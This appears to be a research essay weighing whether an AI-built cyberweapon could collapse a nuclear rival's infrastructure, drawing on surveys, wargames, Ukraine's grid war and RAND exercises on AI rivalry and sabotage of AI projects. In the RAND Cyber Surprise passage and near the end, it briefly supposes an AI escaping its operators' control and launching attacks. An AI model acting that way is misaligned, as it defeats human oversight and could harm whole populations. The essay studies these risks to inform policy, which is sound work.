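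So four of the five leave room for a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, and many foreign officials doubt the fifth. None promises one, and because governments make these statements to discourage attacks, they may do more or less than they said. Threats can also be too large to believe. Acton called the 2018 threat over attacks on command systems disproportionate and thought adversaries might dismiss it as bluster. ITPro's article similarly compares nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack to using a sledgehammer on a fly, since cyberattacks are generally reversible and don't cause mass casualties. That is a good argument about the cyberattacks of 2018, but it doesn't apply to an attack that causes mass casualties.

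### The stability-instability paradox

The best theoretical support for the sixth premise is the stability-instability paradox, which Cold War strategists developed in the 1960s. Mutual assured destruction makes nuclear war less likely, but it also makes lesser attacks safer for the attacker, who knows that the other state has a strong reason not to start a nuclear war over them.

India and Pakistan, a common example, both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999. Pakistan seems to have expected its arsenal to keep India from responding too strongly. The U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* applies the same reasoning to cyberspace, predicting that minor attacks will multiply because major war between nuclear states is so unlikely.

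A subnuclear superweapon would be an extreme test of this reasoning. Even after losing its infrastructure, the victim would have a strong reason not to use nuclear weapons first, because most of its people would still be alive and the attacker could kill them in response. Nuclear retaliation would not restore electricity, and the government could still use its remaining fuel and soldiers to save lives.

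But the paradox protects an attacker only when the attack is much less destructive than nuclear war, so this reason for restraint weakens as the weapon becomes more effective. Suppose leaders expect the blackout to kill 5% of the population and a nuclear war to kill 60%. Retaliating would mean losing another 55%. If they expect the blackout alone to kill 50%, retaliating would mean losing another 10%, and they might accept those deaths to punish the attacker or stop it from continuing.

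The collapse would also take away most of the victim's non-nuclear responses. Schneider distinguishes three ways to reach nuclear use: accident, inadvertent escalation and a deliberate decision. In the interview, she says the evidence points most strongly to the last. A state might choose nuclear use because its conventional forces are weak, as North Korea's are compared with those of South Korea and the United States. A great power without fuel, railways or working ports might be in much the same position. Its nuclear forces, which the cyberweapon would have spared, would be the only part of its military still able to hurt the attacker badly.

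### Surveys on retaliation

Most experimental evidence suggests that people react less aggressively to cyberattacks than to bombs. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and described the results on Good Authority, a political science site. Each person read about an attack on critical infrastructure. Slides published by NSI (2018) show nine versions, all about a US power plant, which varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effect (economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout).

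When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliatory air strikes depended on the weapon:

| How the attacker killed thousands | Support for air strikes in return |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

This design isolates the effect of the weapon well because the researchers kept the consequences the same. But the groups were small, with about 120 people in each if they were equal in size, so each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points. The 20-point gap between cyber and nuclear attacks is quite convincing, but the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is only just large enough to rule out chance.

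Kreps and Schneider also conclude that Americans would see a nuclear response to a cyberattack as excessive. The percentages above are about air strikes, so they don't show this directly. Other research suggests that Americans are less reluctant to use nuclear weapons than one might hope. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

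Kreps and Schneider suggest reasons for the restraint that help in judging how far it would extend. People may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, they may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker, and the deaths may come days later, without an explosion to frighten anyone. After a national collapse, nobody would need to imagine the attack, but the deaths would still be slow and the attacker might still be uncertain.

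Later experiments suggest that both deaths and certainty about the culprit matter. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television reports of attacks on infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation. *Responding to uncertainty*, another survey experiment, argues that the attack's covertness matters most, meaning how sure the victim is of the culprit and how soon it finds out. But a state that wrecked its rival's infrastructure during a crisis would immediately be the obvious suspect, whatever the technical evidence showed.

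These surveys are weak evidence about a national collapse. In Kreps and Schneider's scenarios the attackers struck one power plant, and the respondents were not living through a blackout when they answered. Public opinion might also matter little, because an American president can order nuclear use without anyone else's approval and would have no new polls to consult during a blackout.

### Wargames with 580 players

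Wargames resemble the real decision more closely, because small groups have to argue about what to do. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered a nuclear strike.

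The researchers varied only the cyber situation. Some teams had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a while. Some learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Other teams were in both situations, or neither.

| Team's cyber situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
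| Had the weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Had the weapon, also vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerable only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, teams used them in 9% of games, and every team that did so had the cyberweapon. The researchers had expected that vulnerable teams might strike first out of fear, but vulnerability mostly made players more cautious. Confidence was more dangerous, because teams with the weapon tended to trust it, and many combined it with air or naval attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

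The figures for nuclear use rest on few teams, since 21% is only about six if the four groups were about equal in size. The pattern is still informative, particularly since many players seemed very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. One player who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

Teams that were vulnerable to a devastating cyberattack did not use their nuclear weapons, but this supports the sixth premise less than it seems to. The cyberweapon in the game threatened nuclear command and control, and some players held back because they doubted that their own missiles would fire. A weapon that left nuclear forces alone would not create that doubt, because the victim would know that its missiles still worked even after it had lost power and water.

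The game also stopped before the players could suffer any consequences. They wrote a plan for each crisis, but nobody played the neighbour, and no team had to govern a country where the hospitals had run out of fuel. The results therefore don't show what a cabinet would do in the third week of a blackout.

The game is better evidence about how an attacker would behave. In the second crisis, 82% of teams that had the weapon and were not vulnerable used it against the neighbour's nuclear command system. About 30% of the teams that had not received such a weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. The subnuclear strategy depends on the attacker leaving these systems alone, but most players attacked them once a war had begun. A government that had just shut down a rival's power grid would probably be tempted to do the same, because missiles would be the only threat the rival still posed.

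Some vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders permission to launch nuclear weapons, or decided to let a machine launch them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system, even if the enemy had used no nuclear weapons. North Korea announced a similar policy in 2022, promising an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangered its command system. Under such arrangements, an attack that accidentally cuts communications could trigger retaliation that no national leader has ordered.

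### The attacker's sum

The attacker has to decide whether the chance of retaliation is low enough. Suppose that a successful attack is worth G to the attacker, that nuclear retaliation would cost it L, and that the chance of retaliation is p. The attacker gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so the attack pays on average only if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

Rearranging this gives:

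p < G / (G + L)

| Nuclear retaliation costs | The attack pays only if the chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|
| 10 times the gain | 9.1% |
| 100 times the gain | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times the gain | 0.1% |

If L is 1,000 times G, the attacker must be confident that the chance of retaliation is below 0.1%. The formula also assumes the cyberattack is certain to work. If it has a 50% chance of working, and a failed attack gains nothing but is just as likely to provoke retaliation, the limit falls to about 0.05%.

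No evidence could currently justify that much confidence. If researchers ran 115 games about a full national collapse and no team retaliated with nuclear weapons, the true rate of nuclear retaliation could still plausibly be as high as about 2.6%, or 26 times the 0.1% limit. They would need roughly 3,000 such games without a nuclear response to bring the plausible maximum down to 0.1%, and the results still wouldn't show how presidents would act.

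Leaders have sometimes accepted much larger risks. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and he went ahead with the naval blockade. The formula can explain this if waiting is also costly. Let S be what the attacker expects to lose by not attacking. The limit then becomes:

p < (G + S) / (G + L)

If L is 1,000 times G and S is 100 times G, attacking is the better choice as long as the chance of retaliation is below about 10%. A government that thought a rival was about to gain permanent control over it through superintelligence might set S that high or higher. Desperation is therefore a more plausible reason for using the weapon than the prospect of an easy victory.

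The attacker's loss from retaliation, L, is also uncertain. The victim might fire one warhead at a naval base as a warning and threaten to fire more. This would do the attacker far less damage than destroying all its cities. A smaller L makes the attack look more attractive, but a limited strike is also easier for the victim to order, so the chance of retaliation, p, would probably rise as L fell.

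### What "subnuclear" describes

The word "non-nuclear" could describe the weapon, its effects or the victim's response. As a description of the weapon, it is accurate but uninformative, because software contains no nuclear explosive, and neither does a plague.

It is probably wrong as a description of the effects if the weapon works as *Superintelligence Strategy* claims. Estimated excess deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria came to about 0.09% of the island's population. The same rate across the United States would mean around 300,000 deaths, more than most estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki together. The comparison is very rough, because the storm itself caused some of the Puerto Rican deaths, but the island also received food, fuel and repair crews from outside, and a country that had collapsed as a whole would get much less help per person.

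The victim's leaders decide whether an attack crosses the nuclear threshold, and they may not know what they would decide until it happens. The same software might cross one country's threshold but not another's, or cross it during a war but not in peacetime. The attacker can influence the decision by sparing warning systems and limiting deaths, but it can't design the weapon to guarantee that the victim won't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

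The victim can also lower its threshold for nuclear retaliation beforehand. A government that learned of such a weapon could announce that it would treat the loss of its infrastructure as a nuclear attack, and give its submarine commanders orders to match. The threat might be a bluff. But if L is 1,000 times G, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below about 0.1%, and an attacker who thought there was even a 1% chance that the threat was real would face ten times that risk.

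## What the attacker would gain

The seventh premise is that the attacker gains something worth the risk. A government might want to wreck its rival's infrastructure for any of four reasons, and each depends on different conditions.

| Use | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Delaying the enemy's armed forces | The attacker has forces of its own ready, and they can finish before the enemy recovers |
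| Coercing its government | The victim believes the threat, would rather concede than suffer, and trusts the attacker to stop if it does concede |
| Deterring its attack | The enemy knows about the weapon in advance, and the weapon keeps working for as long as the danger lasts |
| Weakening it for years | The damage outlasts repairs and foreign help, and the attacker does not suffer as badly |

Delay is the most realistic of these gains, but an attacker could achieve it with a much less powerful weapon than the one *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. Coercion is closest to what the paper means by subduing an adversary, but the evidence that cyberattacks can coerce a state is poor.

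### Delaying an army

A short delay can decide a war if the timing is close. Suppose China needs 25 days to take Taiwan and American reinforcements need 22 days to arrive. Closing the reinforcements' ports for four days would make them a day late. If China needed 60 days, the same delay would hardly matter.

In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise, held on 21 July 2026, members of two congressional committees played the American government in a crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The exercise assumed that the attacks would disrupt ports for about three to five days, while railways and aviation kept running. Defense One (2026) describes lawmakers facing similar attacks on the networks that move American troops and supplies. Some attacks caused disruption at once, and others seemed designed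 to keep access for later. The players had to choose which networks to defend first.

An attacker who only wants to delay the enemy's army needs to disrupt the ports, railways and fuel depots that army uses, and has little reason to attack most of the country. Cutting off the water in distant cities would barely lengthen the delay but would greatly increase the risk of nuclear retaliation.

### The blackout in Caracas

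The American raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026 is the best recent example of a cyberattack supporting a military operation. President Trump said afterwards that American expertise had turned off most of the city's lights. General Dan Caine, America's most senior military officer, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the more than 150 aircraft involved.

American officials later gave The New York Times more detail. Most of Caracas lost power for only a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where troops captured Nicolás Maduro were without it for up to 36 hours. The officials said cyber operations had also interfered with Venezuelan radar. Nearly all of this comes from the side that carried out the attack, and neither government has published technical evidence that would let outsiders check it.

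If the account is right, the United States had enough control to turn off a capital's electricity at a chosen moment and turn most of it back on. The darkness made it easier for soldiers in helicopters to capture Maduro, but the blackout did not persuade him to do anything. Venezuela also had no nuclear weapons, so the raid is not evidence of how safely a state could do this to a nuclear power.

### Damage without a follow-up force

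Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that damage done through computers rarely settles a dispute unless the attacker follows it with physical force. States fight over things such as territory, and an attacker doesn't gain territory by switching off a rival's power station. The damage is usually temporary, so unless the attacker uses the interval to take something or to weaken the victim permanently, the victim recovers and is angry about the attack.

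He compares this with Pearl Harbor. Japan's attack in 1941 crippled much of the US Pacific Fleet, and Japan used the months it gained to conquer South-East Asia. If its army had stayed at home, the attack would have achieved almost nothing. Even with the conquests, Japan lost once the United States had rebuilt.

The first of two good replies is that Gartzke was generalising from weak cyberattacks. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that cyber operations have almost always been tactical, and gives three reasons: attackers struggled to predict the effects, to work around secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. He thinks the shortage of experts has been the biggest constraint, and expects AI to remove much of it, making strategic effects significantly more likely. However, his argument is about capability, and doesn't address Gartzke's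 question of what a state does with the damage after causing it.

An attacker may not need an army to exploit the time before the damage is repaired. If two states were racing to build superintelligence, a year without reliable electricity might make one of them lose the race, so temporary damage would give the other a lasting advantage. This is consistent with Gartzke's reasoning, since the attacker still has to use the time.

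A conventional attack after the cyberattack would also remain expensive. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an AI that could simulate a battle accurately might find the easiest route through prepared defences, but that route "would still be far from free". An attacker who wanted to occupy a large nuclear-armed country would be sending troops within range of weapons it had deliberately left intact.

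### Why cyber threats coerce poorly

If the attacker can't invade, it has to get the victim's government to concede. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), test cyber operations against the usual requirements for coercion:

- The victim has to understand the threat and the demand.
- It has to expect that refusing will cost more than complying.
- It has to believe that the attacker can and will carry out the threat.
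- It has to believe that the attacker will hold back if it complies.

They conclude that cyber power has limited value for coercion when a state uses it alone, and considerable value alongside other kinds of pressure.

A subnuclear superweapon would solve some of these problems. A government that had lost its power grid in the middle of a crisis would easily understand the message. Refusing the attacker's demands would also bring enormous harm, whereas most past cyberattacks did too little harm to justify a concession.

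The attacker would find it much harder to reassure the victim that giving in would end the threat. The victim could not check that the attacker had removed its hidden access from thousands of networks, and the attacker would have good reason to keep some for the next dispute. The victim would therefore expect more demands and gain less by accepting this one.

Using the weapon all at once would make this worse. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt works best when a state holds it in reserve, much as kidnappers have leverage only while the hostage is alive. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a weapon that destroys infrastructure "suddenly and comprehensively", and an attacker that had done that would have little left to threaten. It could still threaten to disrupt the repairs, or offer to sell the victim replacement transformers. But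 the victim's engineers would be disconnecting their networks, and its leaders might not want to depend on the attacker for spare parts.

A reversible attack suits coercion better than a destructive one, since the attacker can promise to turn the power back on. But because it disrupts more than it destroys, the victim can probably end it without conceding. It would therefore be difficult for one attack to cause damage that the attacker can reverse but the victim can't repair.

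Smaller demands might be easier to win. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* that the organisers of an exercise on Taiwan want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taipei without starting a war. Such a campaign could strain a government for months, but it seems unlikely to produce surrender, the concession that would matter most.

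### Proving that the weapon exists

Cyberweapons are also hard to use as credible threats. If a state shows how it would enter a rival's power grid, the rival learns what to fix, but if it shows nothing, the rival may assume that it is bluffing. Missiles do not pose this problem, because a state can parade them without making them easier to shoot down. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists the difficulty of signalling intent among the features of cyber conflict.

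Even a little disclosure could ruin a nationwide threat. In the example of 100 independent operators, the attackers need to disable at least 80. If a demonstration helps defenders find and remove the attackers' access at 21 of them, only 79 remain, and the attackers could not carry out the threat even if every remaining attack worked.

The attacker could try to get around this in three ways. It could demonstrate the weapon on one operator, using a method it uses nowhere else. This would prove its skill, but not that it has access to the rest of the country's operators. It could reveal a weakness that the victim can't fix quickly, such as a flaw in controllers that take a year to patch, and set a deadline of a few weeks for its demand. Operators might still be able to disconnect the controllers. Finally, if its AI visibly outperformed everyone else's, it could rely on that reputation and might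 not need to demonstrate its access, because rivals would assume it had it.

Reputation is the most promising of these, and probably the one AI helps most. If AI could find new ways in faster than defenders closed the old ones, losing some access after a demonstration would matter less, because the attacker could threaten to break in again. But the victim would have to believe in an ability it had never seen at full scale, and believe in it strongly enough to give up something important.

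### Ukraine's power grid under bombardment

Russia's air campaign against Ukraine is the best modern evidence on whether destroying infrastructure makes a country surrender. Russia began attacking the grid systematically with missiles and drones on 10 October 2022. On 23 November, strikes disconnected all the nuclear power stations under Ukrainian control from the grid, and most of the country lost electricity for a time.

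The attacks became more destructive in 2024, when Russia concentrated on power stations. Between March and the summer, Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half its peak demand the previous winter. The International Energy Agency warned that the shortfall in the coming winter could reach 6 gigawatts. In January 2026, strikes left around 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating in freezing weather, and President Volodymyr Zelensky declared a state of emergency in the energy sector, but Ukraine was still fighting after more than three years of these attacks.

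Opinion polls suggest that the first winter of blackouts barely changed Ukrainians' views on giving up territory. In September 2022, 87% told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that their country should not give up any territory under any circumstances. In December, after two months of strikes on the grid, 85% said so. By the end of 2024, the share had fallen to about half of Ukrainians. But in those two years Ukraine had also lost many soldiers, failed in a major offensive and begun to doubt its foreign support, and the polls can't isolate the effect of the blackouts.

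The campaign may have won Russia a smaller concession. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine agreed to pause attacks on energy sites for 30 days, although each accused the other of breaking the agreement. But Ukraine had been hitting Russian oil refineries, so the pause is better evidence that two countries able to hurt each other may agree to hold back than that one of them can dictate terms.

Ukraine's case differs from the hypothetical one in several ways. Its people thought surrender might cost them their country, so they had more reason to hold out than a government asked to abandon a distant ally. Its allies sent generators, transformers and air defences, and it imported electricity from the European Union. The attacks came in waves, so engineers could repair equipment and learn between them. A sudden collapse of all critical infrastructure, with no help from abroad, would be far worse than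 what Ukraine endured, and someone who believes in the superweapon can fairly say that the effects of a shock that size are untested.

In attacking Ukraine's power grid, Russia had advantages that a cyberattacker would lack. Its missiles physically destroyed turbines and transformers, it could strike a plant again after repairs without finding a new way into the plant's systems, and its army was in Ukraine. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If Russia couldn't force surrender under those conditions, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks software alone would succeed against a nuclear power.

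### Deterring an attack

A rival can give in to deterrence more easily than to coercion, because it only has to refrain from attacking and doesn't have to admit that anyone has threatened it. The weapon's owner doesn't need to set a deadline or spell out the details. Hints may be enough, as when American officials took the Chinese diplomats' remarks about Volt Typhoon as a warning over Taiwan.

*The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026) argues that China built its hacking operations to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a war, and that the United States currently lacks a credible deterrent against them. If that is right, ordinary hacking already gives China some of the benefit of using AI-built cyberweapons this way.

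A nuclear state can already deter an invasion of its own territory, so a cyberweapon would be most useful for deterring attacks too small for a nuclear threat to be believable. A government considering a blockade of an island might not believe that its rival would start a nuclear war over it, but might believe that the rival would shut down its ports. A threat against a few sectors would be more credible than one against the whole country, because attacking the whole country would again risk nuclear retaliation.

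The weapon would also have to be ready every day for decades. Cyberweapons lose effectiveness over time, and the owner might not notice that it had lost access until it needed to use the weapon. Even if the owner could keep the weapon ready, successful deterrence would protect the status quo, while subduing a rival requires changing the status quo.

### Weakening a rival for years

An attacker might simply want its rival to be poor, without seeking a concession. Because it would make no demand, it would avoid the problems of credibility and reassurance, but its gain would depend entirely on the damage lasting.

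Economies tend to recover faster than the initial destruction suggests. Suppose an attack cuts a country's output by 20%, and rebuilding then raises annual growth by five percentage points. Assuming for simplicity that normal growth is zero, output returns to its old level in about four and a half years. West Germany, much of which had been in ruins in 1945, had regained its pre-war output by the early 1950s. A country keeps its engineers, factory designs and trading partners unless the attack kills or drives away a large part of the population. An attack that did so would be much more likely to provoke nuclear retaliation.

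The attack would also harm the attacker. The United States and China buy a great deal from each other, so either would lose suppliers and customers if the other collapsed. Other powers would gain without having taken any risk. The victim would probably spend the next decade arming itself against the attacker.

The strongest case for this use is again an AI race, where setting a rival back a few years might be enough. But an attacker who wants to slow down a rival's AI can attack data centres and the power lines that supply them, and doesn't need to shut down hospitals.

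### A "splendid first cyber strike"

All these calculations change if the victim can retaliate in kind. Cold War strategists used the phrase "splendid first strike" for a surprise attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. In testimony to the US Senate in March 2025, Mitre described an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that it could make a "splendid first cyber strike", which would completely disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace.

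An attacker could try to achieve this by disabling the computers that the enemy's hackers use. That seems unlikely to work completely, because hackers can work from other countries with ordinary equipment, and payloads already planted in the attacker's infrastructure may need no further orders. The other method is for the attacker to fix its own networks before attacking. A state with a large lead could do this, because an AI that finds flaws in the enemy's systems can also find them in the state's own. But the state would have to get its power and water companies to install the fixes, which no country has done well so far.

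The strike could succeed without disabling every cyberattack the victim had prepared. A victim left with 15 of its 300 prepared cyberattacks could disrupt only 15 operators, which would be painful but not a national collapse, whereas a few surviving nuclear warheads are enough to deter. A splendid cyber strike is therefore easier to achieve than a splendid nuclear one, but it is also much less useful, because it protects the attacker only from retaliation by computer and leaves the victim's missiles in place.

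Without such protection, the advantage of attacking shrinks quickly. Suppose the attacker gains 20 from the attack, keeps that gain whatever happens, and would lose 100 if the same attack were made in return. It then gains on average only if the chance of retaliation is below 20%. Two states that could wreck each other's infrastructure would have good reason not to attack it, just as nuclear rivals don't attack each other's cities.

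If two states had hidden access to each other's infrastructure, the balance between them would be less stable than the nuclear one. Submarines can survive a first strike, but the victim of a cyberattack may lose its access to the attacker's systems when its own computers go down or when the attacker patches those systems. Both sides would therefore be tempted to strike early.

### RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise

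RAND has tested how officials might react to a sudden lead of this kind. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. One of the scenarios was Cyber Surprise. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on that scenario, describes six sessions. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials, who acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises an American president in emergencies.

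In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which analyses, writes and repairs software. As LING MAO starts work, the United States begins to lose its long-held access to Chinese networks, because flaws are disappearing at unprecedented speed. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple Taiwan's networks just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. The culprit could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or somebody else exploiting the confusion.

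Many players wanted an aggressive response. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining American access before it vanished, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a permanent shift in power more than a temporary setback, and thought this could justify risking retaliation. Yet they had little reliable intelligence about what the Chinese system could do, or even about how far comparable American models had advanced.

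In the scenario, the players are first alarmed by a defensive move, China's repair of its own software. China could have had ordinary reasons for the repairs, but the players still took them to mean that one of their weapons would soon stop working. A real government could cause the same panic by patching its networks well.

Other exercises suggest that fear of a lasting disadvantage made players more aggressive. The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces an account of wargames in which experts played American cabinet members after a massive cyberattack by Russia, China or Iran. Those players put recovery first and disagreed about retaliation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. In another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights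 from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), the players' response depended on who they thought was behind the attack.

These are discussions among a few experts, so they show how people reason better than they predict what a government would do. The Cyber Surprise players all represented the United States. Every session also combined the loss of access with attacks on American companies, so the game can't show how much of the aggression each caused. Real officials would have more time to consult and more to lose.

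### Sabotaging a rival's AI projects

The players who wanted to sabotage LING MAO had arrived at the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.), which is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, and because every state expects this, none makes the bid.

The argument for sabotaging a rival's AI project begins with the threat to the state that is behind. The leader may get superweapons and be able to dictate to everyone else, or it may lose control of its AI and everyone may suffer. Either outcome would threaten the survival of the state that is behind, so it has a strong reason to act before the project is finished. It also has the means, because AI projects depend on large data centres that are difficult to hide and fairly easy to damage. It could start by spying, then covertly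 interfere with the training of a model, and finally bomb the data centres.

A subnuclear cyberweapon makes this fear more urgent. It is supposed to work without touching submarines, so having them might not reassure a state that fears what a rival's AI could invent. An AI that can build the weapon can probably also patch its owner's networks, so cyber sabotage would become harder the longer the threatened state waited. Mitre warns that beliefs about what AI can do may matter as much as what it can actually do, so even a mistaken fear could lead to an attack.

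Delaney examines whether this would happen, with the United States as the leader and China as the fearful rival. He uses three premises: China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

He thinks Chinese intelligence would follow American progress closely and would probably have months or years to notice a lead opening up. But more of China's influential people doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, so China might miss the danger. He thinks China would not feel powerless mainly because it has a nuclear deterrent, and a believable subnuclear superweapon would weaken that reason. If it raised his estimate for the premise about China's expectations from 70% to 90%, his overall figure would rise from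 about 25% to 32%.

Delaney lists possible acts of sabotage in decreasing order of likelihood, from cyberattacks and cut cables to missile strikes and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. China would not trust American promises about the use of superintelligence, because nothing could enforce them once the United States had it. But China might hold back because it feared escalation, or because it expected to catch up by copying or stealing American models. It would also have no obvious moment to act, because AI improves gradually and the United States could keep each step too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that unclear limits can still deter, and that a series of small attacks could show where China's limits were.

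The United States might not back down. It could move its AI training into hardened underground sites or spread it across many places, or it could dismiss Chinese threats because China had not followed through on earlier "final warnings". Delaney still thinks American leaders would probably prefer a deal, particularly if China also agreed to slow down.

His 25% is the chance that all three premises hold. The same estimates give a 42% chance that China feels threatened and carries out damaging sabotage, which requires only the first two. They also give about a 17% chance that China does this and the United States refuses to back down. That last case is the most dangerous, and not much less likely than deterrence working. His numbers are personal judgements, but anyone who uses them to argue that MAIM is unlikely is also accepting a considerably higher chance of a serious attack on American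 AI.

The sabotage might also be hard to recognise. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign attack in time to respond. Because data centres draw power from the public grid, an attack on one could black out a nearby city. Delaney suggests that those who want sabotage to remain a workable threat should favour data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure.

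RAND is using a game called Breakwater to study when competitors would attack each other's AI projects and what would stop them, according to its *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) gives a reason for restraint. It argues that the U.S. and Chinese governments both want to avoid a war that starts from a misunderstanding, and cites their November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

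Frelinger and Mueller propose preparing to survive the arrival of advanced AI, whoever builds it first, rather than trying to win or slow the race. A country that could restore its power and water within days would have less to fear from a rival's cyberweapon, and so less reason to bomb the data centre that might produce it. Unlike sabotage, this preparation doesn't depend on correctly predicting what the rival's AI will be able to do. But it offers little protection if the leader loses control of a superintelligence, which is Hendrycks's other reason for sabotage.
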